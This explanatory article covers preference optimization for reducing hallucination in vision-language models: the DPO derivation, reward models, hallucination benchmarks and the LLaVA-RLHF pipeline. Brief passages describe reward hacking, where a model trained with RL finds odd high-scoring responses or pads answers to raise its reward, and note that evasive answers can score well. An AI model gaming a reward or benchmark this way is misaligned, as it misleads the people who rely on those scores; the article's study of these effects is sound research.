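# Preference optimization for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

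## What visual hallucination is and how preference training works

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and documents, and describe surroundings to users with impaired sight. The answers often mention things that are not in the image or misdescribe things that are. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. One common way to reduce them is preference optimization, in which developers collect two responses to the same image, one more accurate than the other, and train the model to raise the probability of the more accurate response relative to the other. Researchers first used this method on text-only language models.

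A vision-language model might describe a photo of a man riding a bicycle past one parked car as "A man rides a bicycle past two parked cars while a dog runs beside him." The sentence is fluent and mostly right, but it adds a second car and a dog that are not in the photo.

### The parts of the model and how developers tune them

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers (vectors), a connector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with a simple version of this design. Its encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. The encoder cuts the image into small squares and produces a vector for each one, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels,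 cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 256 vectors. The connector is a single matrix that maps each vector to the length of the language model's word vectors. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, go into the language model in one sequence with the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model then predicts the answer one token at a time. In the bicycle photo, the parked car might cover a couple of dozen visual tokens, which are the only evidence available to the language model that there is one car and not two.

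Newer models keep this plan with refinements. The connector in Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one visual token. Some recent models drop the encoder and feed the squares almost directly to the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang et al., 2026) compared the options on equal data and computing budgets. An encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well as a pretrained one, but models with no encoder trailed on questions about images, even with a language model enlarged by as many parameters as the encoder would have had.

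The model is then tuned to imitate examples. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first adjusted only the connector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, and kept the other two parts fixed. They then adjusted the connector and the language model on 158,000 example answers, made up of conversations about a photo, detailed descriptions, and questions that need some reasoning. The training loss is the negative log-probability of each token in the example answer, given the image, the prompt and the answer so far, so lowering it makes the example more probable. Qwen follows the same order at a far larger scale, training the connector alone on 67 billion tokens before training all the parts together. A model tuned this way is the usual starting point, or base model, for preference training.

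### Kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in the response that the image does not support. The bicycle sentence has two hallucinations. It mentions a dog that is not in the image (an absent object), and it describes "two parked cars" when the image shows a different number (a wrong count). The model could also have called a red car blue (a wrong attribute), put the car on the wrong side of the road (a wrong position), or said the man was pushing the bicycle instead of riding it (a wrong action).

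In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected about 1,400 responses from Muffin, an open model of that year. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Absent or wrong objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes 10.0% and actions 5.3%, with the rest miscellaneous. Human evaluators in the same study also found hallucinations in 45.9% of responses from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model.

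The boundaries between kinds of hallucination are partly a matter of convention. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) and *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) both place wrong numbers under attributes, whereas Yu and colleagues treat them as a separate kind. Conventions also affect how many errors are counted. Under the rules in *HalLoc* (2025), which concerns the exact tokens where an error occurs, the dog is one object hallucination, and the claims that it runs and that it is beside the man are not counted as further errors. A stricter rule could count three errors in the same clause.

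Tuning on example answers does not remove these errors, and it can add to them. Many of the examples are faulty. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's from captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the images. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, note that some of the resulting answers do not match their images and are hard to filter out. Accurate examples can also do harm if they name details that the model in training cannot make out. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on detailed captions from the stronger Qwen3-VL. Its score on a standard test of object hallucination fell below the untuned model's 85.87%, and it fell further as they added captions. The likely reason is that a model can lower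 its imitation loss by learning which details usually appear in such captions, whether or not it can find them in the image. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, edited out of the training captions whatever the model could not answer questions about, so that "three limousines" became "vehicles". Human judges then found 17.1% of the statements in a LLaVA model's descriptions wrong, against 33.4% with the unedited captions, though the descriptions also shrank from 109 words to 55. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a similar pattern in text-only models, arguing that training and evaluation reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues stress a different problem, the lack of negative feedback. The imitation loss raises the probability of "one parked car" but never marks "two parked cars" as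 a mistake, so "two" becomes less likely only because "one" becomes more likely, as happens to every other alternative.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Preference training supplies that negative feedback. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of an input x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For a vision-language model, x is the image and the prompt together. For the bicycle photo, y⁺ could be "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car" and y⁻ the sentence with the extra car and the dog. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard recipe, in which the model writes both responses and a labeler (a person or another model) picks the better one. Pairs can also come from other sources, but then they may not be on-policy data, meaning responses that the model being trained would be likely to produce.

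Labelers disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so the mathematics treats a choice as a probability. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden score r, the reward, and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference matters: adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO depends on this. The model also assumes that a single number can stand for everything a labeler cares about. A short accurate description and a long one with a single error have to sit on the same scale, and nothing in the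 formula fixes how much detail is worth one mistake.

The older way to use such data begins with a reward model, a separate network that learns the scores. Developers often start from a copy of the tuned model and add a final layer that outputs one number. They then adjust it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

averaged over all pairs. If the reward model scores both responses equally, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If it puts the accurate bicycle sentence one point ahead, the loss drops to 0.313, and if it puts the sentence with the dog one point ahead, the loss rises to 1.313.

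In the next stage, reinforcement learning trains the vision-language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Writing p(y|x) for the probability of a response under the model in training and p₀(y|x) for its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, the goal is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where E is the average over responses that the model in training generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained one drifts away. The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from. Without a penalty, training can find odd responses that score well and read badly, a failure known as reward hacking. The constant β sets how much drift a given gain in reward can buy.

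This procedure works but is cumbersome. Sun and colleagues, who brought it to vision-language models, had to keep four networks in memory at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy of it from before training, the reward model, and a network that estimates future reward.

### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that the same goal can be expressed as a loss on preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They call the method direct preference optimization (DPO).

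The derivation starts by asking which model would be the best possible one under the penalized objective, for some fixed reward r. It has a closed form:

p′(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model p′ multiplies each reference probability p₀(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/β), a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible response y, so that the probabilities add up to one. For one input x, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p′). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero when p equals p′ and negative otherwise, so no other model does better.

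For example, suppose the prompt is "How many parked cars are there?" and the only answers are "one" and "two". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, their rewards are 0.1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for "one" is e, or 2.718, and the factor for "two" is 1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 1.087 and 0.600, which sum to Z = 1.687, so the best model answers "one" with probability 0.644 and "two" with probability 0.356. At β = 1, the same rewards would raise the probability of "one" only from 0.40 to 0.42, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model would be ten times as large.

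Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[p′(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

For any reward function, an answer's reward therefore equals β times the log ratio of its probability under the optimal model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the input. In the toy case, this gives 0.048 + 0.052 = 0.1 for the answer "one" and −0.052 + 0.052 = 0 for the answer "two", which are the original rewards.

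Computing β log Z(x) directly is infeasible because Z sums over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of just 20 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same image and prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. In the toy case, 0.048 − (−0.052) gives the correct gap of 0.1 without Z. The term cancels only because the input is shared. If the preferred response described the bicycle photo and the rejected one a different photo, the difference β log Z(first photo) − β log Z(second photo) would remain.

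The last step is to put the model in training, p, in the place of the unknown optimum p′, and to ask that it make the labelers' choices probable, just as the reward model had to. The result is the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log[p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Computing the DPO loss for a pair of responses requires the log-probability of each response under the model being trained and under the frozen reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as reinforcement learning in text-only tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

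Reinforcement learning and DPO are equivalent at the optimum, but they behave differently during training. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses and scoring them, while DPO trains only on the pairs in its dataset, so it affects the model's other responses only indirectly.

### A worked example

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. Before the first update, the model in training is identical to its reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 for every pair. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the accurate bicycle sentence by 2 and lowers that of the sentence with the dog by 8. The margin, which is the difference between the log ratios, is now 2 − (−8) = 10. Multiplying it by β gives 1, so the loss falls to −log σ(1) = 0.313. Training can also produce the same margin in a much less desirable way.

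| State of the model | Log ratio, preferred | Log ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred response gains | +2 | −8 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Both responses lose | −3 | −13 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the second row, the accurate sentence has become about seven times as probable as it was at the start (e² is 7.4). In the third, it has fallen to a twentieth of its starting probability. The objective favors neither row, because the loss and the strength of the next update depend only on the margin, which is the same in both.

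The preferred response can lose probability during training, even though each update pushes it up and the rejected response down, because both pushes act on the same parameters and can interfere. In the bicycle example, both responses open with "A man rides a bicycle past". A response's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, so these six words contribute equally to both sides and cancel out of the margin. The training signal therefore comes only from "one" versus "two" and the words that follow. Language models have similar internal representations for different numbers, so lowering the probability of "two" can also lower that of "one".

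Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and show that it happens even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small text-only model, to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of it went to "Yes". Probabilities must add up to one, so when both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses become more likely, and the loss function has no term that controls which ones. This can be harmless if the probability goes to another wording of the accurate answer, but for the bicycle photo it could as easily go to "several parked cars". Their analysis links the effect to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations. That is some reason to expect it in hallucination data, where the two responses may differ in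 a single word, although their experiments involved no images.

Measurements on longer responses resemble the third row of the table. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) ran ordinary DPO on a 410-million-parameter text model and found that the log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by 11.90 while that of rejected ones fell by 26.35. The margin between them, which DPO optimizes, still grew by 14.45. When they weakened the penalty on rejected responses that were already improbable, the margin grew by only 8.48 to 8.90, but the log-likelihood of preferred responses rose by slightly more than 1. For vision-language models, *mDPO* (2024) instead adds an anchor term to the loss that keeps the preferred response from losing probability.

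## How hallucination and detail are measured

Researchers measure hallucination by running the model on images whose contents people have already labeled and counting the mistakes, because a lower training loss does not show that the model has become more accurate at describing images. The tests detect different kinds of mistake, and only some also measure how much of the image a response describes. Without that measure, a model can appear to improve by saying less.

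### Counting wrong objects

Many of the tests build on CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It uses photos from COCO, a public dataset in which people outlined and labeled 80 kinds of object and also wrote captions. CHAIR gives two rates:

object-level rate = wrong objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

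response-level rate = responses with at least one wrong object / all responses

A program splits the response into words, turns plurals into singulars, and uses a list of synonyms to match words to the 80 kinds, so that "player" becomes "person". It treats pairs such as "hot dog" separately, so that it doesn't count a dog. It then checks each object against those in the image's outlines and human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because the outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables, while people writing captions leave out much of what they see. Using either source alone made the rates too high, since correct mentions then counted as errors.

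Suppose the true objects in the bicycle photo are a person, a bicycle and a car. The table also shows coverage, the share of these objects that the response names, which neither CHAIR rate measures.

| Response | Objects found | Object-level rate | Any wrong object? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man rides a bicycle past two parked cars while a dog runs beside him." | person, bicycle, car, dog | 1 of 4 (25%) | yes | 3 of 3 |
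| "A man rides a bicycle past two parked cars." | person, bicycle, car | 0 of 3 | no | 3 of 3 |
| "A man rides a bicycle." | person, bicycle | 0 of 2 | no | 2 of 3 (67%) |

The second response gets a perfect score despite giving the wrong number of cars, because the program turns "cars" into "car" before checking. The program also doesn't detect wrong colors, positions or actions, or invented objects outside the 80 kinds. These gaps are large, since almost 59% of the corrections that Yu and colleagues collected concerned something other than a wrong or absent object.

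The third response also has no errors, but it leaves out the car. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) warns that CHAIR rates are incomplete without recall, another name for coverage, because short responses may contain few hallucinations and still be unhelpful.

Longer responses have a higher response-level rate even when accuracy per object stays the same. If each object a model mentions has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of responses that name three objects will contain an error, compared with 65% of those that name ten. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked models either to "Generate a short caption of the image" or to "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second prompt, LLaVA's captions were about 40% longer, its response-level rate rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and its object-level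 rate rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. LLaVA had a lower object-level rate than MultiModal-GPT with the first prompt and a higher one with the second.

Object HalBench is a version of CHAIR for long descriptions. In the setup that Yu and colleagues used for *RLHF-V*, the model describes 300 COCO images, using eight prompts to make the result less dependent on wording. ChatGPT picks out the objects that each response mentions, which they found more accurate than exact matching against a word list. The response-level rate leaves out responses that mention no COCO object. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* compared this method with the original CHAIR and found both "significantly noisy". Gains on either test depended heavily on which hallucinations it could detect, so they did not necessarily mean that the model had improved by as much.

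### Asking yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the problems of prompt wording, length and word matching. It consists of questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", half about objects in the image and half about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. The last group, which they call adversarial, is meant to catch models that guess from context. For the bicycle photo, it might include a traffic light.

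The scores need careful interpretation because a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy and an F1 score of 66.7%. F1 combines precision (here 50%) with recall (here 100%). On the random questions, LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and reached an F1 of 68.65%, only about 2 points higher than a model that always answers "yes".

POPE tests only whether objects are present, so it cannot detect when a model miscounts cars. A model may also answer "no" when asked about a dog and still include a dog in its description. Sun and colleagues found that a model's yes-or-no results sometimes disagree with its detailed descriptions, which was one reason they built a test with open questions.

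### AMBER and its coverage score

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines both approaches on 1,004 images chosen to avoid pictures common in training data. Annotators listed all visible objects, including background ones such as floors, along with objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate. The model is given the prompt "Describe this image," and a program extracts the nouns from its response, keeping those on a master list of all the objects annotated in the dataset. The scoring uses no language model, so it is inexpensive and repeatable, but it misses invented objects that are not on the master list.

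Each description gets an object-level CHAIR rate, a mark for whether it contains any wrong object (Hal), and a Cover score:

Cover = true objects named / all true objects listed

Another score, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had predicted a model would hallucinate. Cover depends on how thorough the object list is. If the list for the bicycle photo also included the road and the sky, the caption's Cover would fall from three of three to three of five.

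The AMBER results show why one metric is not enough to measure both hallucination and detail. Of nine models, GPT-4V had the lowest object-level hallucination rate (CHAIR), at 4.6%, and the highest coverage, at 67.1%. Yet 30.7% of its descriptions contained a wrong object, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL, which covered only 49.4% of the objects. A response that names more objects has more chances to include a wrong one. The overall AMBER Score averages F1 on the yes-or-no questions and one minus the CHAIR rate. It leaves out coverage, so Qwen-VL came second overall with the lowest coverage of the nine models.

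AMBER's yes-or-no questions also cover attributes, numbers, actions and whether two objects touch. Wang and colleagues calculated precision and recall on the questions whose correct answer is "no", so a model earns no credit by always answering "yes". LLaVA's F1 on this measure was only 32.7%. The questions might still miss an invented second car in an image that shows only one, because annotators typically recorded a number only when an object appeared more than once.

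*Measuring the Measurers* (2024) examined six hallucination benchmarks, including POPE, AMBER and MMHal-Bench. The captioning tests, including AMBER's, had poor parallel-forms reliability, meaning equivalent versions of the same test gave noticeably different scores. Tests with open questions were more reliable overall than those with fixed answers, but less valid. Tests judged by a language model were slightly less repeatable because the judge adds some randomness.

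### Judging free-form answers

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to measure many kinds of hallucination in answers to open questions. It has 96 image-question pairs, one for each combination of 12 object topics and eight question types. The types include attributes, counting, spatial relations, whole-image descriptions, and questions about something that is not in the image. For the bicycle photo, a question of the last type might be "What color is the dog's collar?", and a good answer would point out that there is no dog. The team chose the questions adversarially, keeping ones on which an early 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated, and reports that other models also hallucinate on them.

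GPT-4 judges the answers without seeing the image, because its public interface accepted only text at the time. It receives the question, the model's answer, the names of the objects in the image and a standard answer written by a person. It uses these to score the answer from zero to six and decide whether it contains a hallucination. In a check on answers from LLaVA-13B and IDEFICS-80B, GPT-4 agreed with people on whether there was a hallucination in 94% of cases.

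Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the text describing each image is incomplete. For the bicycle photo, the list "person, bicycle, car" would show that the dog was hallucinated but not whether the car's color was right. They therefore used GPT-4 only to score how informative the answers were, and had people judge the hallucinations. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later sampled 100 comparisons between answers from six models, and people agreed with GPT-4's verdict in 85 of them. They too blamed missing image information. On their own benchmark, where GPT-4 receives a description averaging 706 words, agreement was 96 out of 100. The 85% is not directly comparable to the 94%, because it measures agreement on which of two answers is better, not on whether a single answer contains a hallucination.

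The test is also small, with 96 questions, 12 of each type. At a hallucination rate near 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence of how they would compare on other questions. Sun and colleagues add that short or evasive answers can score well, and recommend also using a separate test for helpfulness.

MHumanEval uses human annotators instead of an automatic judge. Yu and colleagues took 50 samples from Object HalBench and all 96 from MMHal-Bench, and asked annotators to label each hallucinated passage as concerning objects, positions, numbers or something else. This can give a much higher hallucination rate than an object-only test. GPT-4V had a wrong object in 13.6% of its Object HalBench responses, but annotators found some hallucination in 45.9% of its MHumanEval responses. The two tests use partly different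 questions, so the wider definition of an error may not explain the whole gap. MHumanEval is expensive to run and gives no coverage score, and its results depend on who the annotators are.

### Why results from different papers do not match

LLaVA-1.5-7B is the usual starting point for experiments in this field, so many papers report its scores before any preference training. These scores differ between papers even though the model is the same.

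| Source of the score | Object HalBench, response level | Object HalBench, object level | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF-V* | 54.5% | 27.8% | 1.86 | 63.5% |
| *mDPO*, own test | 54.7% | 15.9% | 2.19 | 57% |
| *mDPO*, reprinted from other papers | 53.6% | 25.2% | 2.11 | 54% |

The first two rows agree almost exactly on how many responses contain a wrong object, but differ by nearly 12 points on the share of mentioned objects that are wrong. One possible cause is that the two scorers count repeated mentions differently. If the bicycle caption mentioned the man three more times, a scorer that counts each object once would find one error in four objects, or 25%, while a scorer that counts every mention would find one in seven, or 14%. The response-level rate would not change, because the response contains an error either way. Neither paper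 gives enough detail to confirm this. The scorers may also use different methods to find objects, although that would probably change the response-level rate as well.

The *mDPO* table lists its own results and the reprinted ones under separate headings and labels the reprinted ones "Not Directly Comparable". Comparing results across the two headings is misleading. For example, HA-DPO, a preference-training method, has a reprinted object-level rate of 19.9%, which is worse than the 15.9% that *mDPO* measured for LLaVA-1.5-7B with no preference training.

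Papers sometimes use the same name for different measurements. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) reports "Object HalBench" results from 500 images, one prompt and exact word matching, instead of the benchmark's 300 images, eight prompts and ChatGPT. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) averages the object-level and response-level rates and calls the result CHAIR. AMBER calculates CHAIR by averaging the rates for each response, whereas Object HalBench divides all wrong mentions by all mentions. If one response has one wrong object out of four and another has none out of two, AMBER's method gives 12.5% and Object HalBench's gives 16.7%.

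Scores from AMBER's fixed program seem more consistent across papers. The original paper gives LLaVA-1.5 a CHAIR rate of 7.8% and a coverage of 51.0%, and *mDPO* measured 7.4% and 51.8% for the 7B version. This evidence is imperfect because the AMBER results do not specify the model's size, and *mDPO* lists the same figures for the 7B and 13B versions.

The most likely source of disagreement on MMHal-Bench is the judge, because "GPT-4" covers several models that OpenAI has released or changed over time. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared two versions on MT-Bench, a text-only test with a similar kind of judge. GPT-4 gave one model's answers an average of 3.36, while GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answers 2.48, which is 26% lower. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* found a smaller difference, with GPT-3.5 giving slightly higher scores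 than GPT-4.

Reported MMHal-Bench scores for the same model can differ by more than the effect of training. Scores for untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B range from 1.86 to the 2.22 in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, a spread of 0.36, while *mDPO* training raised the model's score by 0.20. Scores for trained models also vary: Sun and colleagues gave their 13B model 2.53, but *RLAIF-V* lists it at 2.02. A gain is therefore meaningful only when the same group scores the model before and after training with the same scorer. Even then, the scores need to be compared at equal coverage to rule out a gain that comes from naming fewer objects.

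## Reward models trained on human comparisons

In 2023, Sun and colleagues released LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses. The results depend heavily on how well the reward model detects hallucinations, and a standard reward model detected them poorly.

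### The LLaVA-RLHF pipeline

Sun and colleagues first improved the tuning data. They kept 98,000 of LLaVA's conversations, held back another 60,000 for later stages, and added 122,000 human-annotated examples: 83,000 yes-or-no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions and 23,000 captions.

They then collected human comparisons on 10,000 of the held-back conversations. The tuned model wrote alternative versions of the last response, and crowdworkers chose between them for about $3,000 in total, or 30 cents a comparison. The instructions put honesty before helpfulness, so workers picked the response with fewer hallucinations and chose the more helpful one only if the two were tied. For the bicycle photo, "A man rides a bicycle" should beat the sentence with two cars and a dog, although it leaves out the real car, but it should lose to "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car".

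Under this rule, no amount of extra detail makes up for an additional hallucination. The Bradley-Terry model does not specify how to weigh the two. The reward model still learns only which response won, not why. Yu and colleagues later criticized such whole-response rankings for not showing which words are wrong.

The reward model was initialized from the tuned 13-billion-parameter model and used to train both a 7B and a 13B vision-language model. The team trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. The prompts were the first questions of the other 50,000 held-back conversations, plus 22,000 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They skipped later questions because earlier answers in a conversation might already contain hallucinations. Training took about 500 steps, with β, the weight of the penalty for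 drifting from the starting model, set to 0.1.

### Longer answers and factual augmentation

With a plain reward model, the vision-language model learned to raise its score by writing longer but no more accurate answers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which started as a copy of a model that already hallucinated and so often missed the same errors in the answers it scored. Answer length, however, is easy to detect without using the image.

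Factually augmented RLHF gives the reward model text about the image along with the image itself. For COCO photos, this text is the five human-written captions from the dataset. For multiple-choice questions, it is three written explanations of the correct answer. The reward model receives the text both when it learns from 10,000 human comparisons and when it scores new responses. The vision-language model never receives it, so users don't need to supply captions.

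If five captions of the bicycle photo mention a man, a bicycle and a car, the reward model can compare the response with the captions and lower its score for mentioning the dog. The second car is harder to catch unless a caption gives the number of cars. Captions also leave out many true details, so a reward model that relied on them too much could penalize a correct mention of a street sign.

Sun and colleagues also added rule-based scores. A correct answer to a question with a known answer earns 2 points, and an incomplete response loses 8. A length term divides the number of tokens by the maximum, 896, and multiplies the result by −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for questions that need complex reasoning, where longer answers get a small bonus. Adding 100 tokens to a detailed description therefore lowers its score by about 4.5 points. On the Bradley-Terry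 scale, a 4.5-point lead corresponds to a 99% chance of winning the comparison, so the longer description gets a higher total only if the reward model rates it almost certain to beat the shorter one.

### What each stage contributed

Sun and colleagues tested the stages separately on the 7B model. LLaVA-Bench measures general helpfulness by having GPT-4 rate answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4, whose score is set at 100.

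| Tuning data | Reinforcement learning | MMHal-Bench score | LLaVA-Bench | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | none | 1.3 | 81.0 | 76.0 |
| Original LLaVA | plain, 7B reward model | 1.4 | 85.4 | 78.2 |
| Improved | none | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| Improved | plain, 7B reward model | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Improved | plain, 13B reward model | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 |
| Improved | factually augmented, 13B reward model | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 |

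Plain RLHF raised GPT-4's ratings of answers on LLaVA-Bench, but it did not raise the MMHal-Bench score of the model with improved tuning data. Factual augmentation raised that score by 0.3. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, because the factually augmented version also added the rule for correct answers.

The paper reports a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench, which roughly matches the rise from 1.3 to 2.1. Of that 0.8-point gain, 0.5 came from the tuning data, before any human comparisons. This split is uncertain because the paper's detailed results put the original 7B model at 1.55 instead of 1.3. By those figures, better tuning data accounted for 0.21 of a total gain of 0.50. The 13B model's score rose from 1.11 to 2.43 after tuning and to 2.53 after reinforcement learning, so better tuning data accounted for nearly all of its gain.

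Reinforcement learning also did not reduce the share of MMHal-Bench answers that contained a hallucination. That share went from 67% to 68% for the 7B model and from 55% to 57% for the 13B model, changes well within the noise of a 96-question test. The benchmark score could still rise because the judge rewards informativeness as well as accuracy. Answers might also have contained fewer errors each, which would not show up in a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer.

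The drop on POPE came with a shift toward answering "no". The 7B model answered "yes" 47.1% of the time after tuning and 41.8% after factually augmented training, although half of the objects in the questions are present. Its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.8% on the random questions and rose slightly, from 80.2% to 80.7%, on the adversarial ones. The training seems to have made the model a little more cautious, but also more likely to deny objects that are present.

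One tuning experiment shows how much caution can distort the MMHal-Bench score. A model tuned on LLaVA's original data plus only the yes-or-no questions scored 2.0 on MMHal-Bench, higher than with the full mixture, but its LLaVA-Bench score fell to 30.4. This is likely because the model had learned to answer in a word or two.

### Labels for parts of a description

Annotators can mark the wrong passages in a response instead of comparing whole responses. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) took this approach in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* to build M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 image descriptions. InstructBLIP, an open model released that year, generated four descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO photos. Ten annotators then labeled spans of text as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. "Analysis" covers interpretation that the picture can't confirm,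 such as a remark that a street scene "captures the hustle and bustle" of city life. Implausible interpretations count as inaccurate.

The reward model is InstructBLIP with its output layer replaced by a classifier that labels each sentence at its end. A sentence with any inaccurate or unsure span counts as inaccurate. On held-out descriptions, the version with two classes (accurate and inaccurate) was right 79.2% of the time. A version that classified individual spans reached 83.9%, but it could not be used on new text because it needed the end of each span marked in advance.

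The two-class model gave very high scores to analysis, probably because a vague remark about the mood of a scene is easy to recognize as harmless. Selecting responses with it would therefore have favored opinion over description. Gunjal and colleagues switched to a model with analysis as a third class. Its accuracy was lower, at 71.4%, but only because it had to make an extra distinction. When the accurate and analysis classes were merged, it did about as well as the two-class model.

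In best-of-n selection, the vision-language model writes n responses and this reward model picks the one with the best average score per sentence. Averaging keeps a response from scoring higher just because it has more sentences. The method does not change the vision-language model's weights, but generating 64 responses for every answer takes 64 times as much computation as generating one.

### Fine-grained DPO

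Gunjal and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP directly on the labeled spans with a variant of DPO. Each span is a separate training example. For a span s, let x be everything before it, including the image, the prompt and the earlier part of the response, and let

r = log[p(s|x)/p₀(s|x)].

The loss is −log σ(βr) for an accurate span and −log σ(−βr) for an inaccurate one, with β = 0.5. Spans of analysis add nothing to the loss. In the bicycle sentence, training would make "A man rides a bicycle" more probable and "two parked cars" and "while a dog runs beside him" less probable.

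Because this loss has no second response, it penalizes any drop in the probability of an accurate span, whereas ordinary DPO can let the preferred response lose probability. If an accurate span's log-probability falls by 3, its loss rises from 0.69 at the start to 1.70, so training pushes the probability back up. However, without a second response, the term β log Z(x) from the DPO derivation does not cancel. The span loss leaves it out and in effect uses the starting model's own probability as the dividing line between good and bad. The loss also gives no accurate alternative to "two parked cars", so nothing directs the lost probability toward "one parked car".

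People judged the results on 50 new COCO images, using the share of words in inaccurate passages and leaving analysis out of the count.

| Method, applied to InstructBLIP | Inaccurate words |
|---|---|
| No change | 29% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis ignored | 17% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis penalized | 30% |
| Best of 16 responses | 18% |
| Best of 64 responses | 13% |
| Worst of 64 responses | 47% |

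Fine-grained DPO thus cut the error rate by 41% and best-of-64 selection by 55%. In the worst-of-64 test, the responses the reward model ranked lowest were much worse than average, which suggests that its scores track accuracy. Best-of-16 selection with the same reward model also lowered the share of inaccurate words in other systems, from 19.5% to 16.6% for LLaVA and from 52.4% to 29.3% for mPLUG-Owl. The mPLUG-Owl change is a 44% reduction, although the paper's abstract gives 57%.

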